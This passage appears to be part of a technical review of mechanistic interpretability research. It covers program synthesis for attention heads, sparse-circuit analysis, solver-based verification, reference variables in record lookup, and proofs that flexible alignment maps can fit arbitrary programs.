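The result of replacing an attention head with a program means little unless we also know what happens when we delete the head. Suppose a model loses one point of accuracy with the program in place. If it also loses one point when the head outputs nothing, the test hasn't shown that the program does the head's job.

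### Python programs for attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a separate language model to write programs for all 1,664 attention heads in BERT (144 heads), GPT-2 (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3.2-3B (672).

On a given text, a head's attention weights form a table A with one row per token. The network computes the table from its activations:

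A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K contain the head's queries and keys, and d is the length of each query and key. The program has to produce the same table from the text alone.

Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories and put the largest 2.5% of them into a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern, with access to libraries for arithmetic and grammar. The model revised the function once, after seeing the texts on which the first version did best and worst. The full set of programs cost about $150.

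To rank the programs, the researchers compared each predicted table Â with the real one:

IoU = (sum of the smaller of A and Â in each cell) / (sum of the larger of the two)

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the program gives all its weight to the first, the score is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.67. Since each row of attention weights sums to one, a score of 0.67 always means that the head puts 80% of its weight where the program does.

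An earlier stage of the project, Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, includes this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
parse the sentence with a grammar library
for each word, and each word that depends on it:
    weight[word, dependent] = 1
    weight[dependent, word] = 1
weight[first token, first token] = 1
weight[last token, first token]  = 1
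divide each row by its total
```

In "The dog chased a cat", the program makes "chased" attend equally to "dog" and "cat", and "dog" attend equally to "The" and "chased". The program suits a model like BERT, whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

A reader can find faults in this program that would be hard to see in a table of weights. The full code treats the position of a word as the position of a token, so it uses the wrong positions after any word the model splits into several tokens. The program is short partly because it calls a parser, which is itself a trained neural network.

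For most heads, including 95.8% of those in GPT-2 and all but about one of the 704 in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. With the best available program for each head, the average IoU was 0.79 for Llama. Hayes and colleagues give two averages each for GPT-2 (0.69 and 0.61) and TinyLlama (0.74 and 0.67). BERT's heads were harder to match, and a substantial fraction of all heads scored below 0.40.

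Many of the programs that match heads well are simple. A large share of GPT-2's heads give most of their attention weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it often occurs when a head has little to contribute.

### Replacing heads and deleting them

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention tables, replacing the heads with the highest IoU first. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

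Using programs from the wrong category instead raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. The difference is large, but a wrong program can do more harm than no program because it makes the head copy information from the wrong tokens. Deleting the heads did less harm than giving them wrong programs.

Comparison with deletion is therefore the harder test. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think the heads replaced first were mostly attention sinks, whose removal hardly affects the model.

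The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and everyday reasoning. Scores did not drop significantly when programs replaced up to 30–40% of heads. But deleting the same heads gave nearly identical scores until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each test had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. For these two models, the perplexity results are better evidence for the programs than the multiple-choice results.

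### Where a head looks and what it copies

Even a perfect program of this kind would explain only half of what a head does. The head's output at token i is

outputᵢ = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ × (W hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the residual stream at token j and W is a fixed matrix that determines which information the head copies. The program replaces A and leaves W and hⱼ as they were. If "chased" attends to "dog", the head might copy the word's meaning, or whether it is singular, or that it is a noun. The same program fits all three cases.

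The program also takes its input from the text, whereas a real head takes it from the residual stream, which earlier layers have changed. If we intervene on an earlier head, a later head may attend to different tokens, but a program replacing that later head will not. Hayes and colleagues call their replacements interchange interventions, but the replacements don't copy activations from a second input, so they don't test these links between heads.

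Gao and colleagues found a case in which one attention head depends on information copied by another. In Python, one can add an item to a set with `.add` and extend a string with `+=`, so a model has to keep track of a variable's type. When the code contains `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` into the residual stream at `set()`. When `current` appears again, a second head uses the copied name to attend to `set()` and copies its type. A text-based program could also direct attention to `set()` by searching for the line that defines `current`, but it would not use the name that the first head had copied.

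Other replacement components can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, which researchers train to imitate parts of a network in a more readable form. In a small network whose workings were known, the transcoders matched the network's outputs but replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations.

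### Closing a quotation mark

The sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI are a better starting point for explaining both where a head attends and what it copies. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest parameters to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in Python and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

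One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it amounts to this program:

```
is_quote = 1 at a quotation mark, 0 elsewhere
type     = positive at a double quote, negative at a single quote
at the end of the string:
    find the token where is_quote = 1
    copy its type
    answer with a double quote if type is positive, otherwise a single quote
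```

Two neurons in the first layer compute `is_quote` and `type`. A later attention head uses `is_quote` as its key, which determines which tokens it attends to, and `type` as its value, which determines what it copies. A program for the attention pattern alone would contain only `is_quote`. That program would fit the pattern equally well if the head copied `is_quote` instead of `type`, but the model could then no longer determine which quotation mark to use.

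Gao and colleagues also tried to connect this circuit to an ordinary transformer. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and trained maps that translate activations between the two. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's `type` to resemble its value for a single quote. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, its probability of answering with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change for another task had a weaker effect.

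*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of what even these small models compute remain unexplained.

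### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task may find one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and found several such circuits.

The clearest example used a nonsensical task that no model would learn from ordinary text. After a phrase such as "when Rita went home," the circuit had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

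The circuit for "he" and "she" looked sensible but misrepresented the model's attention pattern. An attention head that gives most of its weight to the name in the full model attends equally to every token in the circuit. The head works in the circuit only because the remaining value nodes are active at names and almost nowhere else.

In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. All the sentences used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by reading the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer. The full model gave the right answer 81% probability on average in those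 cases, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule.

One cause is the rescaling in layer normalization. Suppose many nodes each add a little to the score of the right word. If the search removes most of them, the total becomes small, but the rescaling makes it large again, so the few remaining nodes seem to be enough. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, although they didn't always generalize better.

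Drori replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against this way of finding circuits, not against sparse training itself.

### Checking every input with a solver

The tests of the 2-SAT program used random samples, but an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can sometimes cover every input in a stated set. The solver takes equations and conditions, and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. To compare a circuit with a program, a researcher writes the circuit's arithmetic as equations and adds the condition that the two outputs differ. Any solution is an input on which the circuit and the program disagree, and if there is no solution, they agree on the whole set.

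Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used this method on a program for a quote-tracking circuit based on the work at OpenAI. The program matched the circuit on every example in the data, but the solver found a short sequence where they differed. For a double quote between two exclamation marks, the circuit gave a single quote and the program gave a double quote. The program's answer is correct in Python, so the program described the correct behavior more accurately than the circuit's actual behavior.

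Larger transformers are difficult to check this way because layer normalization, which also prevented some translations into RASP, involves square roots and division, and attention multiplies queries by keys, which are both unknown until the input is fixed. Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with simpler functions and removed its layer normalization through further training, with almost no loss in its ability to predict text.

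Somani then looked for a small circuit that always chose the same quotation mark as the correct program. A circuit with 17 edges was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with square and curly brackets, one circuit was right on all the prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The only bracket circuit that got every new prompt right included all 144 attention heads. Somani concluded that it would be necessary to build a circuit that a solver could check.

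### Programs that could be removed

Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by their identity and position. The test set had 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. The replacement caused some errors, so Somani retrained the whole model to correct them. The first two attempts failed, but after a bug fix and a change in the training objective, the model chose the right mark on every prompt.

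But when Somani removed both programs, the model still made the same choices, so the programs were not needed for its behaviour to be exactly right.

The table gives the number of correct choices at each stage.

| Stage | With both programs | With both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs inserted, no training | 1,257 | 1,256 |
| Whole model retrained | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Only the program heads trained | 1,280 | 1,256 |

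The first row shows that the other route existed before retraining. Deleting those two heads from the original model still left 1,256 correct choices, so some other part of the network could already do the task on 98% of the prompts. The programs initially added one correct answer. Retraining then improved the other route until it covered the last 24 prompts as well.

A test that only inserted the programs and measured accuracy would have found 98% agreement before retraining and 100% after it, and both figures would have been misleading. (A later section describes a test for unused variables that relies on compiled networks.)

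Somani had seen the same problem in a model with about 8,000 parameters, where ordinary retraining made the program unnecessary. When Somani changed the training to penalize this, a different attention head took over the task. The programs became necessary only after Somani added another penalty and replaced the new head with a program too. In the larger model, penalties made the model's choices less decisive when the programs were absent, but the choices stayed the same.

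Freezing every parameter outside the program heads solved the problem. The parameters still being trained affect only what those heads output, so they have no effect when the heads are removed. Training therefore can't improve any other route, and the number of correct choices without the programs stays at 1,256, as the last row of the table shows. The old route still exists, but the model now needs the programs for the other 24 prompts.

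### What the proof covers

One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three edges. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program head, and from the head to the output. This resembles the quote-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model. Somani verified four properties for all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds:

1. The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as the reference program.
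2. Irrelevant changes to the prompt don't alter the choice. This follows from the first property if the reference program ignores those changes.
3. Each edge is necessary for some prompts. Deleting any one of them makes the circuit wrong on 640, which is every prompt of one kind.
4. Small changes to the final residual stream don't alter the choice.

For the first three, a computer could simply run every prompt. The fourth covers infinitely many possible changes, so it needs a proof. Let r be the final residual stream at the last token. The score for each quotation mark is u·r + b, where u is a list of weights and b is a constant. If no number in r changes by more than ε, the right mark's lead over the wrong one can shrink by at most

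ε × (sum of |u_right − u_wrong| over all entries)

For example, if the lead is 3 and the sum is 150, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.02. In Somani's circuit, the least secure of the 1,280 choices is safe for ε up to about 0.015.

The proof covers only the prompts in the set, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on one prompt outside it. The proof also compares only two tokens, so the full model might score a third token higher than both. The calculation uses exact fractions, whereas real hardware rounds.

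The proof is about a circuit that Somani built. It doesn't show that the original attention head followed the inserted program, and Somani doesn't claim that it did. The program is only part of the circuit: it determines which positions the head attends to, while learned parameters determine what the head copies. The solver proves that the program and the parameters together give the right answer, but the proof doesn't require anyone to understand the parameters.

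### Language models as circuit explainers

Explaining a circuit by hand is slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, even after an automatic search had found them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work.

They used 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles were known. Each transformer began as a RASP program compiled with Tracr. Further training made its parameters resemble those of an ordinary network while preserving each component's role. The agent received the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it made observations, proposed a role and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test failed, it tried again, up to three times.

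The table shows the results for four models available in spring 2026. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category for a component | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of the description, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
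| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The most common of the five categories applied to 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would have scored 44%. The descriptions are a harder test because they have to state what a component does in its particular task.

The scores for the whole task are less informative about the circuits, because an agent can sometimes guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as their agent did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and didn't load the network in four.

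The agents were usually better at proposing roles than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often left part of the proposal unchecked.

The ranking changed on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions as correct and two as partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini, which scored best at identifying tasks, had one correct and seven wrong. It often described a component as helping to produce the answer because the component's activations predicted the answer, even when intervening on the component had little effect.

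## Record lookup in Qwen, Gemma and Llama

Somani had to retrain parts of a model before a program mattered to its answers. Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, instead looked for a program in three ordinary language models and left their weights unchanged. The models were Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the task was to look up a fact in a table of people. The proposed program has two steps:

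```
record = SELECT(table, first or last)
answer = LOAD(table, record, field)
```

The variable `record` is a reference. Like a row number in a spreadsheet, it determines where to look but doesn't contain the data stored there. A model without such a variable might fetch the answer as soon as it reads the question.

### Moving the reference to Alice

In the source run, the model selects Alice and gives her job, doctor. The base run has a different table, in which Alice is a lawyer who lives in Lima, and the question is about Bob's city. Chen and colleagues copied the activations from just after the SELECT step of the source run into the base run. The answer depends on what those activations hold:

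| What the copied activations hold | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| The source run's answer | doctor |
| The record and the field together (Alice's job) | lawyer |
| Only the field (job) | Bob's job |
| A reference to Alice's record | Lima |
| Nothing that the model uses | Bob's city |

The answer was the equivalent of "Lima" in 100% of cases on Qwen and Gemma and 83.3% on Llama. No model ever answered with the source run's field. As in the swaps on looped transformers, the answer takes the record from one run and the table and field from the other.

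The same reference also works for other questions. Chen and colleagues fitted a map for references using only questions about cities. The models could then use those references to retrieve jobs, ages and values that were not in the fitting data, succeeding 79% to 98% of the time. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found similar reuse in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, where the simplest description was a single state that several later operations could read. Blocking the connections from that state removed 75% of the effect of changing it, compared with 15% for similar connections elsewhere. The paper's method also identified the design of 14 of 16 small networks built to test it, though it once reported a shared state where there was none.

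### What a reference contains

A reference could be a name, a position or something else. Chen and colleagues ruled out the name alone by giving two records the same name. The reference picked the right one 91% of the time on Qwen and 96% on Gemma, while text with only the name did so about half the time. However, SELECT can choose only the first or last record. A state that meant "first" would pass the Alice test whenever her record is in the same place in both tables. Such a state would also be hard to distinguish from the instruction that SELECT received.

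There is good evidence that models use positions. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one base run, the first drink was beer and the correct answer was the second, coffee. The source run used different drinks, and the correct answer was the first, tea. Copying the last token's activations from the source run into the base run at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was not the correct answer in either run. Copying them after layer 56 changed it to "tea". The model apparently holds a pointer to the first drink and then replaces it with the drink itself, so an alignment map has to specify the layer as well as the token.

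Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model places an address next to the drink, and a matching pointer at the end of the question lets an attention head find the address and copy the drink. A model that reads left to right can't store Alice's job at the word "Alice" if the job comes later in the text, but *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) explains that it can store an address there. So a probe that fails to find the job at "Alice" doesn't show that the word has no role in the lookup.

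Positions are less reliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed swaps that separate three kinds of reference. Their base text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The base run's answer becomes "jam" if the activations copied from the source run hold the position "second", "ale" if they hold the name "Ann", and "pie" if they hold a direct pointer to the source run's answer.

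With twenty pairs in the list, position almost completely determined the answer at the two ends, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the position signal spread over neighbouring pairs, and names and direct pointers helped to pick out the right one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For one model, they described the score of each candidate answer as a weighted sum:

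score of pair i = (a bump centred on the position) + (a bonus if i has the name) + (a bonus if i is the pointer's target)

This formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A program with only a position variable scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the candidates as equally likely. Li and colleagues also found that the position account fits the ends of a list much better than the middle.

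Chen and colleagues tested the two places where a position works best. Their results are strong evidence that a model uses a reference there, but it might need three variables and a weighted sum, instead of one reference, to pick the tenth of twenty records in a table.

### Right answers from a different lookup

Even when a lookup has an obvious program, a model may carry it out in a different order. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap their contents. A programmer would probably exchange the two values straight away:

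```
contents[R], contents[S] = contents[S], contents[R]
answer contents[R]
```

Their interventions instead favour a program that leaves the original contents alone and redirects the question:

```
box = R
if R and S were swapped:  box = S
answer original_contents[box]
```

Information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from its original mention, and information about the boxes had most of its effect when the model reached the question. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers copied the attention pattern of one group of heads from a prompt that required the other box. This raised the score of the object in that box by 6.79 units. When the other prompt contained different objects but pointed to the same box, copying the pattern raised the new object's score by only 0.26. These heads therefore seem to determine where in the prompt the model reads the answer from, rather than the answer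 itself.

A circuit with 38 of the model's 672 attention heads was right 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Oh and Demberg found the same general mechanism in Llama models, but it used different parts of the attention heads.

Another complication is that a model can have a shortcut for some inputs. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs such as this one:

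```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
what is z?
```

The real programs had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the model had to follow up to four to reach a number. Early in training it guessed among the digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favour numbers on the first lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%. It only later learned to follow the assignments, and ended up more than 99.9% accurate.

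To trace the number, Wu and colleagues changed it in a second copy of each program and copied activations from that run into the original run. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next. But when it was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the model usually still used a shortcut it had learned before the general method, sending the number straight to the final token after the first layer.

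A program that always follows the chain would therefore give the right answers but, for some inputs, the wrong intermediate steps. Where the shortcut didn't apply, Wu and colleagues found separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the relevant subspace worked 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

### From variables to operations

The Alice experiment tests the variable between SELECT and LOAD, but not whether either step is a single operation. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a simple map to each step to predict how the step changes the activations. They wrote the predicted activations into the model and let it continue.

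They developed the method on transformers compiled with Tracr. Twelve steps from these networks carried out six operations, such as reversing a list or shifting it by two places. The method classified each of the 66 pairs of steps as performing the same operation or different ones, by fitting one map to both steps and comparing its errors with those of two separate maps. Sharing a map added no error when the operations were the same and at least 0.27 when they differed, and all 66 classifications were correct. Comparing which attention heads the steps used gave the right answer for only 33 pairs, since the same operation can run on different heads.

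Another test used chains of operations that rotate or reflect a square, where the order can matter. The method fitted each operation separately, then used its own prediction after one step as the input to the next. It was right in all 80 cases. Reversing the order gave wrong predictions for all six pairs where order mattered and right ones for all four where it didn't, as it should.

The language models gave less uniform results. In the table, the fitted LOAD uses the reference predicted by the fitted SELECT, so errors can carry from one step to the next, as they did in the chained tests of the 2-SAT program. The baseline omits the contribution being tested, and the last column gives the reference score that Chen and colleagues chose for each test.

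| Model and type of data | Baseline | Fitted SELECT and LOAD | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, numbers | 94.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, text | 67.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemma, text | 17.5% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Llama, text | 0% | 59.8% | 95.1% |

The evidence is clearest for Gemma. Qwen's score on numbers is the highest, but its baseline leaves little room for improvement. The fitted LOAD also worked to some extent on fields it wasn't fitted on. On Qwen, it retrieved current cities 75% of the time, current jobs 60% and commuting times 93%, while no control exceeded 20%.

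### States that work but normally go unused

Writing a reference into a model and getting the right answer shows that the state is executable, meaning that later layers can compute from it. The model may still get its reference from somewhere else in ordinary runs. Suppose a network computes

answer = the table entry in row (main + spare)

where `main` holds the row number and `spare` is always 0. If a researcher writes 2 into `spare`, the network correctly reads the entry two rows further down. This would work every time, even though `spare` never carries any information in normal use.

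A duplicate variable can also mislead researchers. Chen and colleagues compiled two kinds of network with identical behaviour. In one, later steps read the variable under study, and in the other they read an exact copy of it. A probe would find the same values in both, but changing only the original variable had the predicted effect in 64 of 64 cases when the network used that variable and in 0 of 64 when it used the copy.

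The test for natural use in Qwen and Gemma used pairs of prompts that differ in one place and have different answers. The method writes into a small subspace of the activations. For LOAD and two arithmetic operations described below, copying only the part of the activations in that subspace from one prompt to the other switched the answer 89–99% of the time. Copying everything outside the subspace switched it at most 0.6% of the time.

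The `spare` example would give the opposite result. Since `spare` is 0 for both prompts, copying it would change nothing, and copying `main` would switch the answer. So the test rules out a route that is always empty in normal use, and is considerably better evidence than writing in a state and seeing that it works.

However, the two percentages are less independent than they look. If later layers respond roughly additively, the effects of copying the subspace and copying the rest should roughly add up to the effect of copying everything. So if copying the subspace produces the whole switch, copying the rest will have little effect, even if the subspace works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. A later section describes such routes. Chen and colleagues did not report this test for Llama, so the evidence that Llama naturally uses the reference is weaker.

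### Joining operations from different tasks

If LOAD is a real operation with an input and an output, it should be possible to pass its result to another operation. Chen and colleagues identified LOAD, ADD and COMPARE on three separate tasks, then joined them to check sensor readings:

```
reading   = LOAD(station)
corrected = ADD(reading, correction)
answer    = COMPARE(corrected, threshold)
```

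The operations store numbers in different forms. For each one, the researchers fitted maps that translate its result into a common form or a value in that form into its input. They fitted these maps on the original tasks and didn't adjust them for the sensors. Without translation, copying one operation's output into the next never worked.

| Sensor questions | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| All three operations joined | 80.7% | 81.3% |
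| COMPARE given the state the model itself would produce | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Model answers immediately | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| Model writes out its reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Joined program follows a change of station | 99.3% | 92.0% |

The 90% in the second row is the reference for Qwen's 81%. It measures how well COMPARE works through the same interface when given a good input, but it isn't a strict upper limit, as Gemma's figures show.

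Qwen follows 99% of changes but gets only 81% of the original questions right. The difference comes from questions where the corrected reading equals the threshold. Qwen's joined program was right on only 21 of those 50 questions, but on all 100 where the numbers differed. The published scores imply that changing the station made the numbers unequal in all 50 cases, which removed the comparisons Qwen often got wrong.

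Some changes of station also leave the correct answer the same, so they are easy to get right. Chen and colleagues therefore tried 143 questions where the new answer differed both from the original and from what the program would give if it skipped ADD. The joined program answered all of them correctly, which is good evidence that the later operations use the value they receive.

Outside code calls each operation in the experiment and moves its result to the next, so this doesn't show that Qwen runs the three-step program by itself. When Qwen answers immediately, it is right only a third of the time. In another test, Qwen wrote the correct plan for all 400 questions, but outside code again carried it out. As programs grew to ten operations, accuracy on unequal numbers fell to 85%, but it stayed almost perfect when intermediate results were passed as text.

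The tasks are also regular and involve only a few operations. Questions in ordinary writing may not separate neatly into a record and a field. Finding LOAD in table lookups also doesn't establish that the model uses it to recall facts from training.

### Structure without steps

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how models store structured information, without trying to explain each step that uses it. They start from the problem that adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result as for "dogs chase cats". To keep the order, one can multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding:

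activations = W × (sum of word ⊗ role) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). W and b then convert the table into the network's activations.

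The researchers fitted this equation to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the equation's results, and let the network finish its computation. In small networks that reversed lists, when the equation defined each letter's role as its position from both ends of the list, the output was still correct at least 99.98% of the time. An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly.

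They also found such structure in seven language models and could edit it. In one example, a sentence described a clever doctor helping a lawyer. They moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, much as one would change a field in a record, and the model then behaved as though the lawyer were clever.

The equation replaces the whole process that produced the activations, so it doesn't show the steps in that process. McCoy and colleagues state that they don't claim the network multiplies word and role vectors. A good fit also doesn't identify a unique set of roles. If a network records only each letter's position from the left, an equation with positions from both ends can still fit it perfectly, because the positions from the right can go unused. The result supports part of an alignment map, but a program would also need the operations that read and change these structures.

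### A common test for variables

These studies each use their own tasks, so their percentages are hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides common tasks and data. One part tests how well different methods find a program variable in a model's activations, and scores most of the methods by IIA.

The multiple-choice task in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses the same idea as the Alice experiment. The proposed program first finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter printed there. In one example, the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and C is correct. In the source question, the fourth option is correct and has the label D. Copying the position from the source question should change the base question's answer to A, its fourth label, while copying the answer letter should change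 it to D.

The table gives the best IIA across layers for that position variable and for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Each cell gives the Gemma-2 2B result first and the Llama-3.1 8B result second.

| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 96% / 93% | 88% / 84% | 37% / 66% |
| Selected neurons | 76% / 66% | 80% / 82% | 45% / 64% |
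| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 57% / 66% | 70% / 67% | 46% / 60% |
| All activations at one token | 69% / 69% | 74% / 72% | 36% / 46% |

Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Their features were no better than neurons overall. DAS did best on the position variable, as expected, since it is the only method here that uses the proposed program to learn new directions. Even DAS found little sign of the carried 1, and Mueller and colleagues suggest these models may have no such variable.

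The high scores for position are evidence that the model uses a reference, but they don't show how it finds the right option. The benchmark's program uses a lookup table from questions to positions for that step. The scores also exclude questions that the model gets wrong, so they can't explain its mistakes.

Researchers can get a high score without writing the program. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes a method that needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. It performed about as well as DAS on the benchmark with the same amount of data and training.

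## Untrained networks that pass the test for an algorithm

Most alignment maps in the experiments so far picked out neurons or rotated the activations. If researchers allow any invertible map, they can make almost any program fit.

Sutter and colleagues prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
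2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the program, with one coordinate for each variable, in the right order, and at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

If these assumptions hold, then for any program that does the same task, there is an invertible map for each layer under which the program and the network agree after every interchange intervention. The assumptions are not very demanding for a language model that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

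### A map that works like a lookup table

The three-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers illustrates the idea of the proof. The paper doesn't use this example, and its theorem is about networks that choose from a set of answers, but the same construction works here. Program A, which stores only which number is larger, had an IIA of 6.7% on this network with inputs from 1 to 10.

There are 100 such inputs. Suppose we number them, so that (1, 9) is input 9 and (5, 2) is input 42. Each input gives the hidden neurons a different set of values, so an unrestricted map can replace those values with anything that identifies the input. For example, it can write the input's number in all three coordinates:

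```
input (5, 2):  neurons (3, 0, 7)    become  (42, 42, 42)
input (1, 9):  neurons (0, 8, 10)   become  (9, 9, 9)
after the swap:                             (9, 42, 42)
```

We let the first coordinate stand for program A's branch variable. Copying it from the run on (1, 9) into the run on (5, 2) gives (9, 42, 42), which no ordinary input produces. Before the network can continue, we have to convert this back into neuron values, which we are free to choose. Program A returns 2 after the same swap, so we choose values that make the network return 2, such as 0.5, 0.5 and 3. No ordinary input produces these values either, because Y1 and Y2 are never both above zero. There are 9,900 mixed combinations like this one and infinitely many unused neuron values for every output, so we can make the network match program A after every swap.

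Program A now has an IIA of 100%. We could do this for any program that returns the larger number, including an absurd one:

```
p = x1 × x2
return (the larger of x1 and x2) + p − x1 × x2
```

Copying `p` from (1, 9) into (5, 2) gives 5 + 9 − 10 = 4, so we only need to convert (9, 42, 42) into neuron values that add up to 8. The network never multiplies its inputs. The match comes entirely from the map, which we built by working out the program's output for every swap in advance.

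The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The spare coordinate in each layer keeps enough information to recover the earlier variables, so the next layer's map can use them.

### Perfect scores with random weights

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest maps selected neurons, and the next simplest rotated the activations, as DAS does. The most complex were reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

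The first task was hierarchical equality, in which the network sees two pairs of items and must decide whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. When the map between network and program was a rotation, the program with both equality variables fitted well only in the early layers, as in the original DAS experiments. When the map was a reversible neural network, the same program fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The rotation results had seemed to show where the network computes the two relations, but this evidence disappeared with the more flexible map.

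They then tried the same program on small networks with random weights. The best of five runs had an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

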